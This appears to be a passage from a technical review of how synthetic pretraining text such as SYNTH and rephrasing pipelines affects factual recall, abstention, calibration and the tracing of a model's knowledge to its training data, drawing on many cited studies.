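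A check for leaked test questions found slightly less overlap in the rephrased text than in the original web text, at 735 documents per billion tokens compared with 841. This makes copying an unlikely explanation for the gains. But the check only matches sequences of words, so it can't detect text that shares the test questions' layout but not their content.

*It's All Training* tries to control for format directly. It compares a 600-million-parameter model trained on the synthetic dataset SYNTH with two otherwise identical models trained on ordinary text, one on about 17 passes through English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. Neither of the latter could produce valid multiple-choice answers at first, so the researchers trained both on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 multiple-choice questions. The SYNTH model still led by 16–17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11–14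 points on open-ended ones.

This is good evidence that the SYNTH model's lead didn't come only from learning the answer format, but weaker evidence that the model had stored more facts. The ordinary-text models were trained on questions after pretraining. Allen-Zhu and Li, and Jiang and colleagues, found that questions help least at that stage. SYNTH puts questions into pretraining, so some of its lead could come from seeing them earlier.

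Testing the same facts in several formats would help, including completion of the original sentence. So would supplying the relevant article in the prompt, as Jiang and colleagues did, because a model that gains just as much with the article present has probably become better at answering instead of storing more. A more direct approach would be to give four models the same documents and vary only the added text:

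| Run | Text added to the documents | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ordinary text about other subjects | Nothing relevant to the test |
| B | Questions about other subjects | Practice |
| C | More statements of the tested facts | Exposure |
| D | Questions about the tested facts | Practice and exposure |

If the added texts are equally long, and C and D state each tested fact equally often, the difference between A and B measures the value of practice alone, and the difference between A and C measures the value of extra exposure. Facts stated only in documents would benefit from practice but not from extra exposure, so run B would show whether a pipeline's questions help a model recall the birthday in Thorvik's obituary when none of them mention Thorvik.

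## Does synthetic pretraining teach a model when to abstain?

Synthetic pretraining can teach a model to abstain, but probably only if the synthetic text contains abstentions. Pipelines that write questions from a passage tend to leave them out because the passage holds the answers, so every question in the training text gets a confident reply. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to answer any question about a person with a fact, and so invent a date when a user asks about someone it has no information about. In theory, a calibrated base model says "I don't know" about as often as its training text does, so one trained only on these pairs would never say it.

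### How SYNTH includes uncertainty

The company PleIAs and its academic partners designed SYNTH to avoid this problem. About 50,000 of its 58,698 seed articles are "vital articles", which Wikipedia's editors selected for their importance. The rest cover law, medicine and chemistry. According to *It's All Training*, SYNTH uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles but only the opening summary of the other vital ones. A detail from the body of one of those other articles may therefore never appear in SYNTH.

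A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 writes 100 queries about each segment, with randomly chosen settings for the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of user and the intended result. On average, 80 of these call for a confident answer. Another 10 are "negative", 5 are absurd and 5 are ambiguous, and the replies to these 20 are refusals, corrections of the user or hedged answers.

A second model writes the replies. It receives the query, the segment and a related paragraph from elsewhere in the collection. Before each reply, it writes a reasoning trace in shorthand, with symbols that mark individual claims as certain or uncertain.

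In this design, the second model can check the segment to see whether it answers a query, but the model that later trains on the text has only its memory. The refusals therefore mainly show which questions an encyclopedia passage can't answer. They don't directly show what to do when asked about a person the model has never read about, and it wasn't obvious that the model would learn to refuse in that case too.

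### Subjects outside the training text

The researchers asked models "What do you know about X?" for 500 seed subjects and 600 held-out ones. The held-out subjects came from well-developed Wikipedia articles outside the seed collection and matched the seed subjects in page views and the share that were people. Another model labelled each reply as an attempt or an abstention, split it into single claims and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. Precision here is the share of claims that the article supports, excluding claims it neither supports nor contradicts.

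The SYNTH model in this test is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 1 billion of its 13 billion parameters for each token. The researchers compared it with OLMoE-1B-7B-Instruct, a web-trained model that also uses about 1 billion parameters per token.

| Subjects | SYNTH model abstains | SYNTH model's precision when it answers | OLMoE abstains | OLMoE's precision when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
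| 500 seed subjects | 20% | 82% | 1% | 83% |
| 600 held-out subjects | 67% | 62% | 7% | 81% |
| 302 held-out subjects whose titles never occur in SYNTH | 74% | 55% | 12% | 78% |

The SYNTH model abstained more than three times as often on held-out subjects as on the seed subjects it was trained on, so it had learned to recognize unfamiliar subjects to some extent. If it had only copied the 20% share of refusals and hedges in its training text, it would have abstained equally often on both. But it still declined to describe a fifth of the seed subjects and attempted to describe a third of the held-out ones.

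The SYNTH model failed to abstain on 199 of the 600 questions about held-out subjects. Those answers contained 960 supported claims and 596 contradicted ones, or about three false claims per answer. At that rate, the 401 replies where it abstained would have contained about 1,200 false claims. They contained 299, so abstaining prevented roughly 900.

OLMoE answered 557 questions. Its answers contained 2,459 contradicted claims, about four times as many as the SYNTH model's, and 10,581 supported claims, about 11 times as many. Which model is better depends on how harmful a false claim is.

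### What the comparison leaves open

The two models differ in at least three ways that could affect abstention. OLMoE trained on about 5.1 trillion tokens, compared with 50 billion for the SYNTH model, and its training data probably covered many of the held-out subjects. Its precision hardly changed on those subjects, so abstaining was less warranted. A fairer test would use invented people, who would not appear in either model's training data.

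OLMoE was also trained further to follow instructions, which may have encouraged it to answer, while the SYNTH model was not. Finally, SYNTH contains deliberate refusals. The result shows that refusals in pretraining text can teach some abstention without a separate training stage, but not that synthetic text does so by itself. A direct test would train the same model on SYNTH with confident answers in place of the refusals. Another useful test would add similar refusals to ordinary web text, where they might work just as well.

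The factual scores on seed subjects call for similar caution, because the test covered the articles that SYNTH repeats heavily. A SYNTH model with 600 million parameters reached a precision of 79%, compared with 66% for Qwen3-0.6B, which had trained on over 200 times as many tokens. The mixture model was no more precise than OLMoE or DeepSeek-MoE-16B-Chat, although the articles supported a larger share of all its claims (46%, compared with 33% and 38%).

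### Do the markers of certainty mean anything?

The researchers also checked whether the symbols in the reasoning traces predict accuracy. They called a trace confident if it contained more high-confidence symbols than low-confidence ones, and uncertain if it contained fewer. This time the score was the share of all claims that the article supported, with claims it couldn't settle counted in the total.

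| Model size | Supported after confident traces | Supported after uncertain traces | Reduction in number of claims after uncertain traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% | 9% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% | 15–20% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% | 15–20% |
| 13 billion (mixture) | 50% | 41% | 15–20% |

The smallest model made fewer claims when its trace was uncertain, but those claims were no less accurate than its others. In the three larger models, the uncertainty symbols gave some indication of accuracy, but the difference in accuracy didn't grow steadily with model size. Even in the largest model's answers without an uncertain trace, half the claims lacked support.

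About 6% of the claims were remarks about the speaker, such as "the speaker is afraid", which the judge mostly marked as unsettled. According to the paper, these remarks should narrow the gaps slightly. They could also widen the gaps if the models make such remarks more often after uncertain traces.

### Calibrated to which text?

A model can also express uncertainty through its probabilities. Base models trained on web text are often well calibrated on multiple-choice and open questions, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* measured calibration on open questions by sampling 50 answers to each and grouping those with the same meaning. It used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence, and counted the model as right if that group's answer was correct.

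Training tends to produce this match because a mismatch increases prediction error. According to the paper, this happens only if the model can predict how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing, and only for questions that resemble a reasonable share of the training text. The model is therefore calibrated to its training text, which rewriting changes.

Suppose four independent pages give Thorvik's birthday. Three say 14 March, and one says 15 March because of a misprint. A model calibrated to these pages would give 14 March a probability of 75%. Now suppose a pipeline like Nemotron-CC puts the misprinted page in its top quality tier, so that the wrong date appears seven times, and leaves the other three pages unchanged. Seven of the ten statements now say 15 March. A model calibrated to the new text would be overconfident about the world, because it would give the wrong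 date a probability of 70%.

Generated questions could have a similar effect. If a pipeline generates only questions that can be answered from its passages, a model trained on them may be well calibrated on new questions from the same pipeline but too confident when users ask for a birthday that nobody recorded.

No study seems to have directly measured this in models pretrained from scratch with and without synthetic text. The closest experiment is *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, a fine-tuning study by Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026). They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated the process for five rounds. They tested each version on 600 multiple-choice questions. The original model was overconfident, with an average confidence of 96% and an accuracy of 57%, so they first rescaled its confidence to match its accuracy.

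After five rounds, overall accuracy had barely changed, but average confidence was 4.9 points too high. Among the fifth of answers the model was most confident in, accuracy fell from 87% to 80%.

Training on a model's own answers doesn't have to cause this. If p(y) is the probability the model gives to answer y, and the training answers are exact random samples from the model, the average push on its parameters is zero:

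Σ p(y) ∇ log p(y) = ∇ Σ p(y) = 0

Sumit and colleagues trained a model twice on each of its own answers, using a sampling method that cut off unlikely words. The spread of the model's predictions on those answers fell by 60% over four rounds. In the ideal setup, with one pass and exact sampling, the spread stayed flat, but they ran that version only once.

Rephrasing pipelines also repeat facts, and their rewriting models often avoid unlikely words, so overconfidence is a reasonable concern. But the size of the effect will probably differ, because those pipelines usually use a different model as the rewriter and take their facts from documents. Mixing in other answers can also make a model underconfident. When correct reference answers replaced half of the model's own, its confidence was 19 points too low. Rescaling the model's probabilities afterwards easily corrected most of these shifts,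 even without knowledge of the right answers.

Pretraining text does seem to affect calibration in other ways. Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, pretrained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of text. They report that strict filtering for educational web pages preserved or improved accuracy on science tests but weakened the link between confidence and accuracy. Their measure is coarse because it compares average confidence with average accuracy across whole tests, and the web pages weren't synthetic. Still, many pipelines rewrite pages in the same educational style, and training on the rewritten text could have a similar effect.

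### New facts can damage old ones

Developers often use synthetic text to add facts to an existing model, and fine-tuning studies suggest that this can make the model worse at recalling facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer reliably and 8,000 it couldn't answer at all. They then tested it on other questions it had answered correctly before training, and counted each wrong answer as a hallucination.

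Accuracy on the old facts first rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts.

| Training method | New facts learned | Old facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Known and new facts, all parameters | 95% | 78% |
| Known facts only | None offered | 96% |
| Known and new facts, attention parameters only | 1% | 93% |
| Known and new facts, with self-distillation | About 93% or more | 91% |

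So the new facts caused the damage, not fine-tuning itself. Self-distillation, which penalizes predictions that move away from those of an earlier snapshot of the model, limited the loss to about 2 points while the model still learned nearly all the new facts. In a more realistic test on 15,000 general instructions, ordinary fine-tuning reduced accuracy on old facts by 7.4 points from its peak, or 2.6 points from its starting level.

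Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way. When the new facts concerned invented places with realistic names, such as Bergadena, the model began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. It forgot almost nothing when the names were random codes, even after a million new facts, so storage limits don't explain the loss. This interference is a risk for synthetic documents about people like Thorvik, whose names resemble thousands of others.

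The mix of known and unknown facts in the fine-tuning data also matters. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, taught a model invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions about four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When every question about one attribute concerned people unknown to the model, its accuracy on that attribute for known people fell by more than half. Even a small number of unknown facts lowered accuracy substantially if the training data contained no known facts of the same type. Keeping some known facts reduced the loss, and adding a few near the end of training largely reversed it.

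These results apply most directly to developers who train a finished model on synthetic documents about new subjects. They apply less to pretraining from scratch, where nearly every fact is new to the model and appears among much other text. They suggest that a developer who adds Thorvik's birthday should mix in birthdays the model already knows.

### Refusals have to match what the model knows

Training a model on answers that contain facts unknown to it can also discourage abstention. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a fine-tuning set into single claims and tested the base model, Qwen3-4B, for prior knowledge of each one. They asked five questions per claim, sampled two replies to each question, and counted the claim as known if the model got it right on at least two questions and contradicted it on no more than two.

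They then made three training sets with the same prompts, 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. Only the share of known claims in the answers differed by design. These are the results when they asked the trained models for biographies of 500 people:

| Known claims in the training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
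| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |

All three models were trained on 302 refusals, but only the model whose other training answers stayed within what it had already learned refused often. The other two were also trained on many answers that stated facts they hadn't learned, which probably taught them to guess. The answers in the 100% set were somewhat longer, which the researchers couldn't fully control, but the extra length seems unlikely to explain an increase from 13 refusals to 214.

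In a separate test with questions about invented concepts, a model trained on the researchers' full set of knowledge-matched answers refused 66% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 44% after standard fine-tuning. But it also refused more questions that had answers.

Matching refusals to what a model doesn't know is harder in pretraining, because nobody can test the model's knowledge before it is trained. A pipeline that writes a confident answer about a singleton fact may train the model to guess if it never learns that fact. SYNTH reduces this risk by repeating its facts many times. A pipeline could also test a partly trained model and write refusals for the facts it hasn't learned.

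### Human-written and model-generated documents

The same idea helps explain a surprising comparison between human-written and model-generated training documents. In *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025), researchers fine-tuned three models either on text from Wikipedia or on text that the model had generated itself. They removed claims that failed a check and kept the number of claims equal. These are the results for biographies with Mistral-7B-Instruct:

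| Training biographies | Supported claims | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 1.2% |
| Wikipedia | 54.9% | 26.9% |
| Generated, claims kept at random | 53.4% | 28.5% |
| Generated, claims checked against Wikipedia | 69.5% | 27.6% |
| Generated, claims the model seemed to believe | 76.6% | 29.3% |

The last row uses a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal state whether a claim was true. Across the three models and three subject areas, training on generated text checked against Wikipedia raised the share of supported claims by 4 to 33 points over training on Wikipedia text. Keeping only the claims that the classifier predicted were true generally helped most with rare subjects. The trained versions of Mistral in the table all abstained at similar rates, so their scores differed mostly because some gave better answers.

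This doesn't show that synthetic text is more truthful or better for pretraining. Generated biographies did no better than Wikipedia for Mistral when the researchers kept claims at random. Becker and colleagues also found no benefit from training on a model's own unchecked answers. The generated text probably helped because it came from the model being trained, so it stayed close to what that model knew. Rephrased documents, by contrast, are usually meant to supply facts the model lacks.

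### Teaching abstention after pretraining

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites evaluations in which current models still abstain poorly on many kinds of unanswerable question. Later training can improve this considerably. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen3-8B rarely abstained on short questions, even when the prompt told it to say "I don't know" if unsure. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for any reply that didn't contradict documents from the web, including an abstention, and 0 for any other reply.

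The share of wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. Accuracy stayed about the same when the prompt required a best guess, so the model hadn't simply lost the facts it had learned.

After pretraining, a developer can therefore correct much of the model's habit of always answering. But this method strengthens replies the model already produces at least occasionally. If a model never abstains, the reward has no abstentions to reinforce, so even a few examples of abstention in the pretraining text could make later training easier.

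## Can a model's knowledge still be traced to its training text after rephrasing?

Researchers can reliably trace a model's knowledge to its training text after rephrasing only if the pipeline recorded which source document each synthetic text came from. Without that record, the usual search tools either miss the rewordings or count them as separate sources. This makes it hard to calculate the singleton bound, which depends on source counts, or to decide which questions a model should decline to answer.

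### Searching for phrases

*Infini-gram* (2024) introduced a search engine that can find any exact phrase in trillions of tokens. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All the places where "Thorvik was born on" occurs are next to each other in the list, so the program can count them by finding just the first and last.

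Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, used this engine to link a model's answers to its training text. Their system searches all 4.6 trillion tokens used to train the open model OLMo 2 32B, in four steps:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text.
2. It keeps the longer and more unusual stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
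3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how well their words match the question and answer.

Matching a typical answer to training documents takes about 4.5 seconds. Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer, or that the answer is true.

If a model outputs "Thorvik was born on 14 March 1931" and the obituary contains those words, the system returns the obituary. It misses a rewording such as "Edda Thorvik (b. 14.3.1931)". If the developer trained the model only on rewordings, the system may find nothing, even though the birthday appeared ten times in the training text.

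*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) measured a similar failure in computer code after changing the names of variables and functions. OLMoTrace beat a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than the rival at ranking the true source near the top. Each changed name splits a long match into short fragments that many documents share.

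A more flexible search can find passages with changed, added or missing words. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. It extends the query one word at a time and drops any variant that doesn't occur in the text. It searches 1.4 trillion tokens in under 0.3 seconds.

This should find more rewordings, but because it depends on word order, it could miss a sentence that puts the birth date before the name. It can also match a different fact. Yoneda and colleagues give "gold medal" and "bronze medals" a similarity of about 0.62 out of 1, and "15 March 1931" could easily count as a near match for "14 March 1931".

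### Counting entities and page views

Kandpal and colleagues avoided the problem of wording by counting documents that mention both entities in a fact. The accuracy of these counts depends on identifying the entities correctly, and a name like "Buffalo" can mean a city, a football team or an animal. Gottesman and colleagues gave each entity in Wikipedia a unique identifier. For 66–80% of entities, searching by identifier found more correct passages than searching by name. At least 97% of the passages found by identifier were correct, even when the search returned many. Precision fell to 84% for exact-name searches and to 27% for a looser search that included nicknames.

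Entity counts work much better than phrase searches on reworded text. If all ten rewordings name Thorvik and give the date, the count rises from 1 to 11. But the count doesn't show that all 11 texts come from one obituary. The method also needs a database entry for Thorvik and a way to recognize dates in every format.

Labelling is also slow. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight GPUs to label 3.6 billion tokens. At that rate, labelling OLMo 2's training text would take about 17 years. *MAPLE* (2026) uses a simpler method, searching OLMo 2's pretraining text for the subject and object of each fact. According to the paper, this can miss facts stated in different words.

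Popularity is the easiest measure to obtain because Wikipedia publishes page views. But page views count how often people look up a subject, so they don't change when a developer adds rewordings to the training text.

| | Obituary only | Obituary and ten rewordings | Ten rewordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact phrase from the obituary | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Texts with both the name and the date | 1 | 11 | 10 |
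| Popularity | No change | No change | No change |
| Exposure count | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| Source count | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table assumes that every rewording keeps the birthday and none keeps the original phrase. Entity counts then match the exposure count, but no tool reliably gives the source count. The phrase search gives the correct source count in the first two columns only because it misses the rewordings.

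Another method compares how two texts would change the model's parameters in training, regardless of their wording. *Select or Project?* (2026) tested this with five candidate texts at a time. Given a paraphrase, the method picked the right original 99.3% of the time. Given the model's own response to a paraphrased prompt, it was right only 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It might therefore link a rewording to Thorvik's obituary but fail to link the model's answer to either text. Liu and colleagues also consider such methods too computationally demanding for trillions of tokens.

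### Do phrase counts help detect hallucinations?

If models hallucinate more about things that rarely appear in their training text, counting phrases in that text might help detect hallucinations. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* with two RedPajama models, whose 1.3 trillion tokens of training text are public. They counted how often sequences of one to five tokens from each question, and shorter sequences from each answer, occurred in that text.

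The counts were weak predictors by themselves. Question counts scored about 0.6 on open questions, compared with 0.5 for chance. The probability the model gave to its own answer was more useful. Zhang and colleagues then combined the two in a simple decision tree, and tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers from the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Answer probability only | With question probability and counts |
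|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA (answers come from a supplied passage) | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The large gain on NQ-Open shrinks to about 8.5 points when compared with a single cutoff on the answer probability, which scored 64.2%. Results also varied a lot between runs. Part of the gain came from a group of 57 wrong answers, and in the examples that Zhang and colleagues print from this group, the model had output only "Q:". Such failed replies reveal little about plausible false statements like invented birthdays.

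Rephrasing would probably make counts of exact token sequences less useful. Even in ordinary web text, 44% of the five-token sequences in NQ-Open questions never appear. A pipeline that writes "What is the date of birth of" thousands of times would also make a question about any person's birthday look familiar, even if no document gives that birthday.

### Singleton rates in real text

No study seems to have estimated the singleton rate of the facts in a full pretraining dataset. The closest studies either count something else or set the rate in advance.

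Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, searched OLMo 2's pretraining text for entities whose names appear exactly once. On tests of rare facts, a classifier using the models' internal states scored 84%, while the models' own answers scored 54%. The search shows that exact counts are possible at this scale, but it counts names rather than facts. An article could name someone a thousand times and give their birthday once. Rewording the text would also remove many entities from the list by repeating their names, without adding a new source.

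Uzunoglu and colleagues chose the singleton rate of their scientific data, but their work shows how much the rate depends on what counts as the same fact. Under their rule for materials, water and hydrogen peroxide would count as a repeat, because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen. For DNA, two 200-base sequences counted as a repeat if they overlapped on more than 150 bases.

Another experiment checked that the singleton rate wasn't just a measure of variety. Discoveries still increased when the singleton rate was raised from 0% to 40% with the number of examples fixed at 10,000 and the number of element combinations fixed at 5,000.

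*Forking* (2026) tested the Good-Turing estimate on a real training corpus, using word sequences instead of facts. It estimated how often the token after a short context would be one that had never followed that context in training. The estimates were 86–94% of the measured rates. For one type of context that had occurred once, the estimated rate was 70% and the measured rate was 79%. The estimate assumes independent draws, so repetition within documents may explain part of the shortfall. Rewording would add far more repetition of this kind.

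Counting facts directly requires a program to extract them, and extraction errors can create false singletons. Wang and colleagues report that their extractor found 82.4% of the facts in lists and tables, compared with 48.7% for a simpler one. Suppose tables in two independent articles state the same fact. If the errors are independent, the better extractor finds the fact exactly once with probability:

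2 × 0.824 × 0.176 ≈ 0.29

About 29% of such facts would therefore look like singletons. With the simpler extractor, the figure would be 50%.

### What one exposure leaves in the model

Researchers can also test the model instead of searching the text, because training on a document raises the probability the model assigns to it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, measured this effect in OLMo 2 1B. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of its pretraining, replacing a small part of the text with 7,814 documents of their own. Each document had a partner of similar length and difficulty from the same kind of source, and they chose at random which of the two to insert. They compared this run with the original, which used the same text everywhere else.

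The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document in each pair inserted once. The inserted documents gained 0.0221 nats (units of log probability) per token more than their partners, so insertion made each token about 2.2% more probable on average. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

The effect rarely identifies a single document. With the threshold set to flag 1% of the documents that weren't inserted, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training text, over 99% of the flagged documents would be false alarms. The test caught 52% of the inserted short Stack Exchange posts when those posts had their own threshold.

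Single documents are hard to identify because the difference between partners varies so much. Its standard deviation is 0.0309, which is larger than the average effect. Averaging over 13 pairs reduces this to:

0.0309 / √13 ≈ 0.0086

The average effect is about 2.6 times as large as that, so 13 matched pairs are enough to detect training on a collection about 80% of the time. This assumes a comparison model that differs only in the inserted documents, and an outsider wouldn't have one. With the public snapshot from before this training stage as the comparison model, the test needs 87 pairs.

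Text is easier to trace when it is repeated. The effect grew in proportion to the number of exact copies, up to 32. The test detected 6% of research papers after one copy, 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight.

Training on a reworded text probably raises the original's probability less than training on an exact copy does. When Banaei and colleagues trained the model on text from the LaTeX source files of papers, the effect on the PDF versions was only 35% as large as that of exact copies (95% confidence interval: 10% to 53%). Rewording usually changes a text more than the LaTeX and PDF versions differ. Even at 35%, ten rewordings of Thorvik's obituary would affect its probability only about as much as three or four exact copies.

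A model can also appear to have trained on a document when it has only trained on similar ones. Research papers that Banaei and colleagues held out still gained 0.0421 nats per token in log-probability, because the run included many other papers. That is more than the 0.0232 that a paper gained from its own inclusion. A model trained on thousands of synthetic obituaries might therefore give a higher probability to any obituary, even one that no pipeline used.

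### Facts that came from the rewriting model

Tracing is harder still when the rewriting model adds a fact that isn't in the source. Suppose a rewording of the obituary adds that Thorvik trained in Bergen. This may come from the rewriting model's own training data, or the model may have made it up. A phrase search would return the synthetic text, which could look like evidence for the claim. If the record for that text links to the obituary, a reader can at least see that the obituary doesn't support it.

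To go further back, a researcher needs to know which model wrote the text. They can then ask that model, without showing it the obituary, where Thorvik trained. If it consistently answers "Bergen", the claim probably came from its memory, though it could still be false. To find the original document, the researcher needs the rewriting model's training text, which few developers publish. That text may also be partly synthetic, and the researcher would then have to repeat the search with another model.

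Writing style is a poor substitute for a record of which model wrote a text. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, identified with 98.7% accuracy which model had written passages about financial risk. Accuracy fell to 53.1% after paraphrasing and to 29.0% after a change of style. Detecting that a model rather than a person had written the text remained almost perfectly reliable.

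### Records that would restore tracing

Most of these problems would be much easier to solve if each synthetic text came with a few records:

| Record | What it helps to recover | What it leaves unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier of the source document | Which document a statement came from, and whether that document supports it | Facts that the rewriting model added |
| Name and version of the rewriting model | Which model to test for added facts | Where that model learned them |
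| Prompt | The format requested, and why some details are missing | Whether the model followed it |
| Identifier shared by all statements of the same fact | The exposure count, whatever the wording | Whether the sources are independent |

In the earlier example of an obituary with ten copies on other websites and ten rewordings, matching by meaning finds 21 statements of the birthday. The source identifiers link the ten rewordings to the obituary, which leaves 11 web pages. A check for duplicates then merges the ten copies with the obituary, which gives the correct count of one source. Source identifiers alone would give a count of 11, because each copy has its own web address.

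Matching by meaning is the hardest part to add later. A pipeline like AFCS could do it during generation, with little extra work, by attaching an identifier to each fact it extracts.

*DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind a response by adding source labels to its training data. Keyword search, one of the alternatives in the paper, failed completely on one test with short outputs. But naming a dataset is much less precise than naming a document, and a label such as "synthetic biographies" wouldn't lead anyone to Thorvik's obituary.

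Some open datasets provide part of this information. OLMo 2's training text is public, and most of its pretraining documents include the original web page's URL. Gottesman and colleagues publish entity identifiers for every passage and the step at which each model was trained on it, but their text is ordinary Wikipedia. For synthetic text, *It's All Training* describes the Wikipedia articles behind SYNTH, and the Nemotron-CC paper describes its prompts and quality tiers. These descriptions cover whole datasets, but tracing a birthday requires the same details for each text.

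SYNTH was made from a small collection of articles, so a researcher could search all of them by meaning for a particular fact. If the fact isn't there, the models that wrote SYNTH probably added it. The same search would be much harder for a dataset made from trillions of tokens of web pages.

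## What do paired runs with and without synthetic text show?

Models pretrained partly on synthetic text often score higher on tests than similar models pretrained only on ordinary text. But none of the closest comparisons reports hallucination by fact frequency, so they can't show whether rewording a fact that appears only once in the original text many times reduces hallucination about it to the level of a common fact. A small experiment that adds invented facts to the pretraining text could test this.

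### The closest existing comparisons

Paired runs are training runs that differ in only one property of their training data. Besides the SYNTH and FinePhrase experiments, three studies come close to this standard. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 1,000 models trained on web pages, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) tests SynPro, a method that repeatedly rewrites a small collection of web pages. *Hubble* (2025) compares models trained on planted biographies in their original wording with models trained on paraphrases of them.

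| Study | Held fixed | Varied | Parameters | Training tokens | Recall of facts | False answers, abstention or calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *It's All Training* | Model design, training steps | All of the pretraining text | 600 million | 158 billion | Yes, as part of an average | Not for the web-text models |
| Niklaus and colleagues | Model design, number of tokens | Usually half of the text | 1.2 billion in most runs | 21 billion | Yes, on TriviaQA | No |
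| Kang and colleagues | Model design; size and tokens within each comparison | Kind and share of synthetic text | 100 million to 3 billion | 1 to 200 billion | No | No |
| Yu and Xiong | Model design, source text | Repeating the text, rewriting it or replacing it with new text | 400 million and 1.1 billion | 5.5 to 61 billion | No | No |
| *Hubble* | Model design, number of tokens | Wording of planted biographies and test questions | 1 and 8 billion | 100 billion | Yes, on planted facts | No |

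Wang and colleagues reported accuracy by popularity for their matched AFCS runs, and Lee and colleagues reported accuracy on factual questions for their conditions, but neither group counted false answers separately from abstentions. Miao and Kearns measured hallucination at different singleton rates, but they used copies rather than rewordings.

### SYNTH against Wikipedia and educational PDFs

The 600-million-parameter SYNTH model did better than otherwise identical models trained on English Wikipedia (FineWiki) or educational PDFs (FinePDFs-Edu):

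| Pretraining text | Passes | Multiple-choice tests (22) | Open-ended tests (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWiki | About 17 | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| FinePDFs-Edu | About 1.2 | 25.1% | 13.5% |
| SYNTH | About 2 | 42.2% | 24.3% |

The multiple-choice lead of 16–17 points is weak evidence about stored facts, because both other models scored about as well as random guessing among four options, even after extra training on the format. The open-ended lead of 11–14 points is more informative, but it could have several causes, because SYNTH covers far fewer articles than FineWiki, repeats each one far more often, and adds questions, refusals and reasoning traces.

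A cleaner comparison in the same paper isolates the effect of the reasoning traces. The researchers retrained the SYNTH model without the traces, keeping the queries, answers, token count and random seed the same. Average accuracy on five tests of factual recall fell by only half a point, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, fell from 42.6% to 33.5%. Each model was trained only once, so this result is only suggestive, but it illustrates why testing a model's recall can't replace testing whether it makes false statements.

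*It's All Training* reports only the share of open-ended answers that were correct, but its automatic judge also labelled answers as incorrect, not attempted or unreadable, so the researchers may already have the data to compare false answers. The incorrect share would show whether the FineWiki model hallucinated more than the SYNTH model or just declined to answer more often. The paper's test of abstention did not include either of the two models trained on ordinary text.

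Niklaus and colleagues got nearly the opposite result when they trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on existing datasets. Training on SYNTH gave an average score of 10.03 across their 12 tests, below the 11.82 for FineWeb-HQ, a set of web pages selected for educational quality. On TriviaQA, the scores were 6.07 for SYNTH and 11.62 for FineWeb-HQ.

Two differences probably explain much of the disagreement. The 21-billion-token training run could cover only about a quarter of SYNTH. The tests also differed in format. Niklaus and colleagues showed each model three examples and had it continue the text, whereas the SYNTH researchers asked questions in a chat format with room for reasoning, which closely matches their training text. SYNTH's lead therefore seems to depend on training length and test format.

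### Better averages without better recall

The FinePhrase ablations are a better guide to rephrasing, because half of the text in most runs was ordinary FineWeb-HQ and only the other half changed. These are the results when the model Gemma 3 1B rewrote FineWeb-HQ pages in different formats:

| Other half of the training text | TriviaQA score | Average of 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| More FineWeb-HQ | 11.62 | 11.82 |
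| Passages of extracted knowledge | 10.45 | 11.81 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 11.77 | 13.14 |
| Varied questions and answers | 12.03 | 14.58 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 13.46 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.42 | 14.30 |
| Mathematical word problems | 14.50 | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 15.45 | 14.83 |

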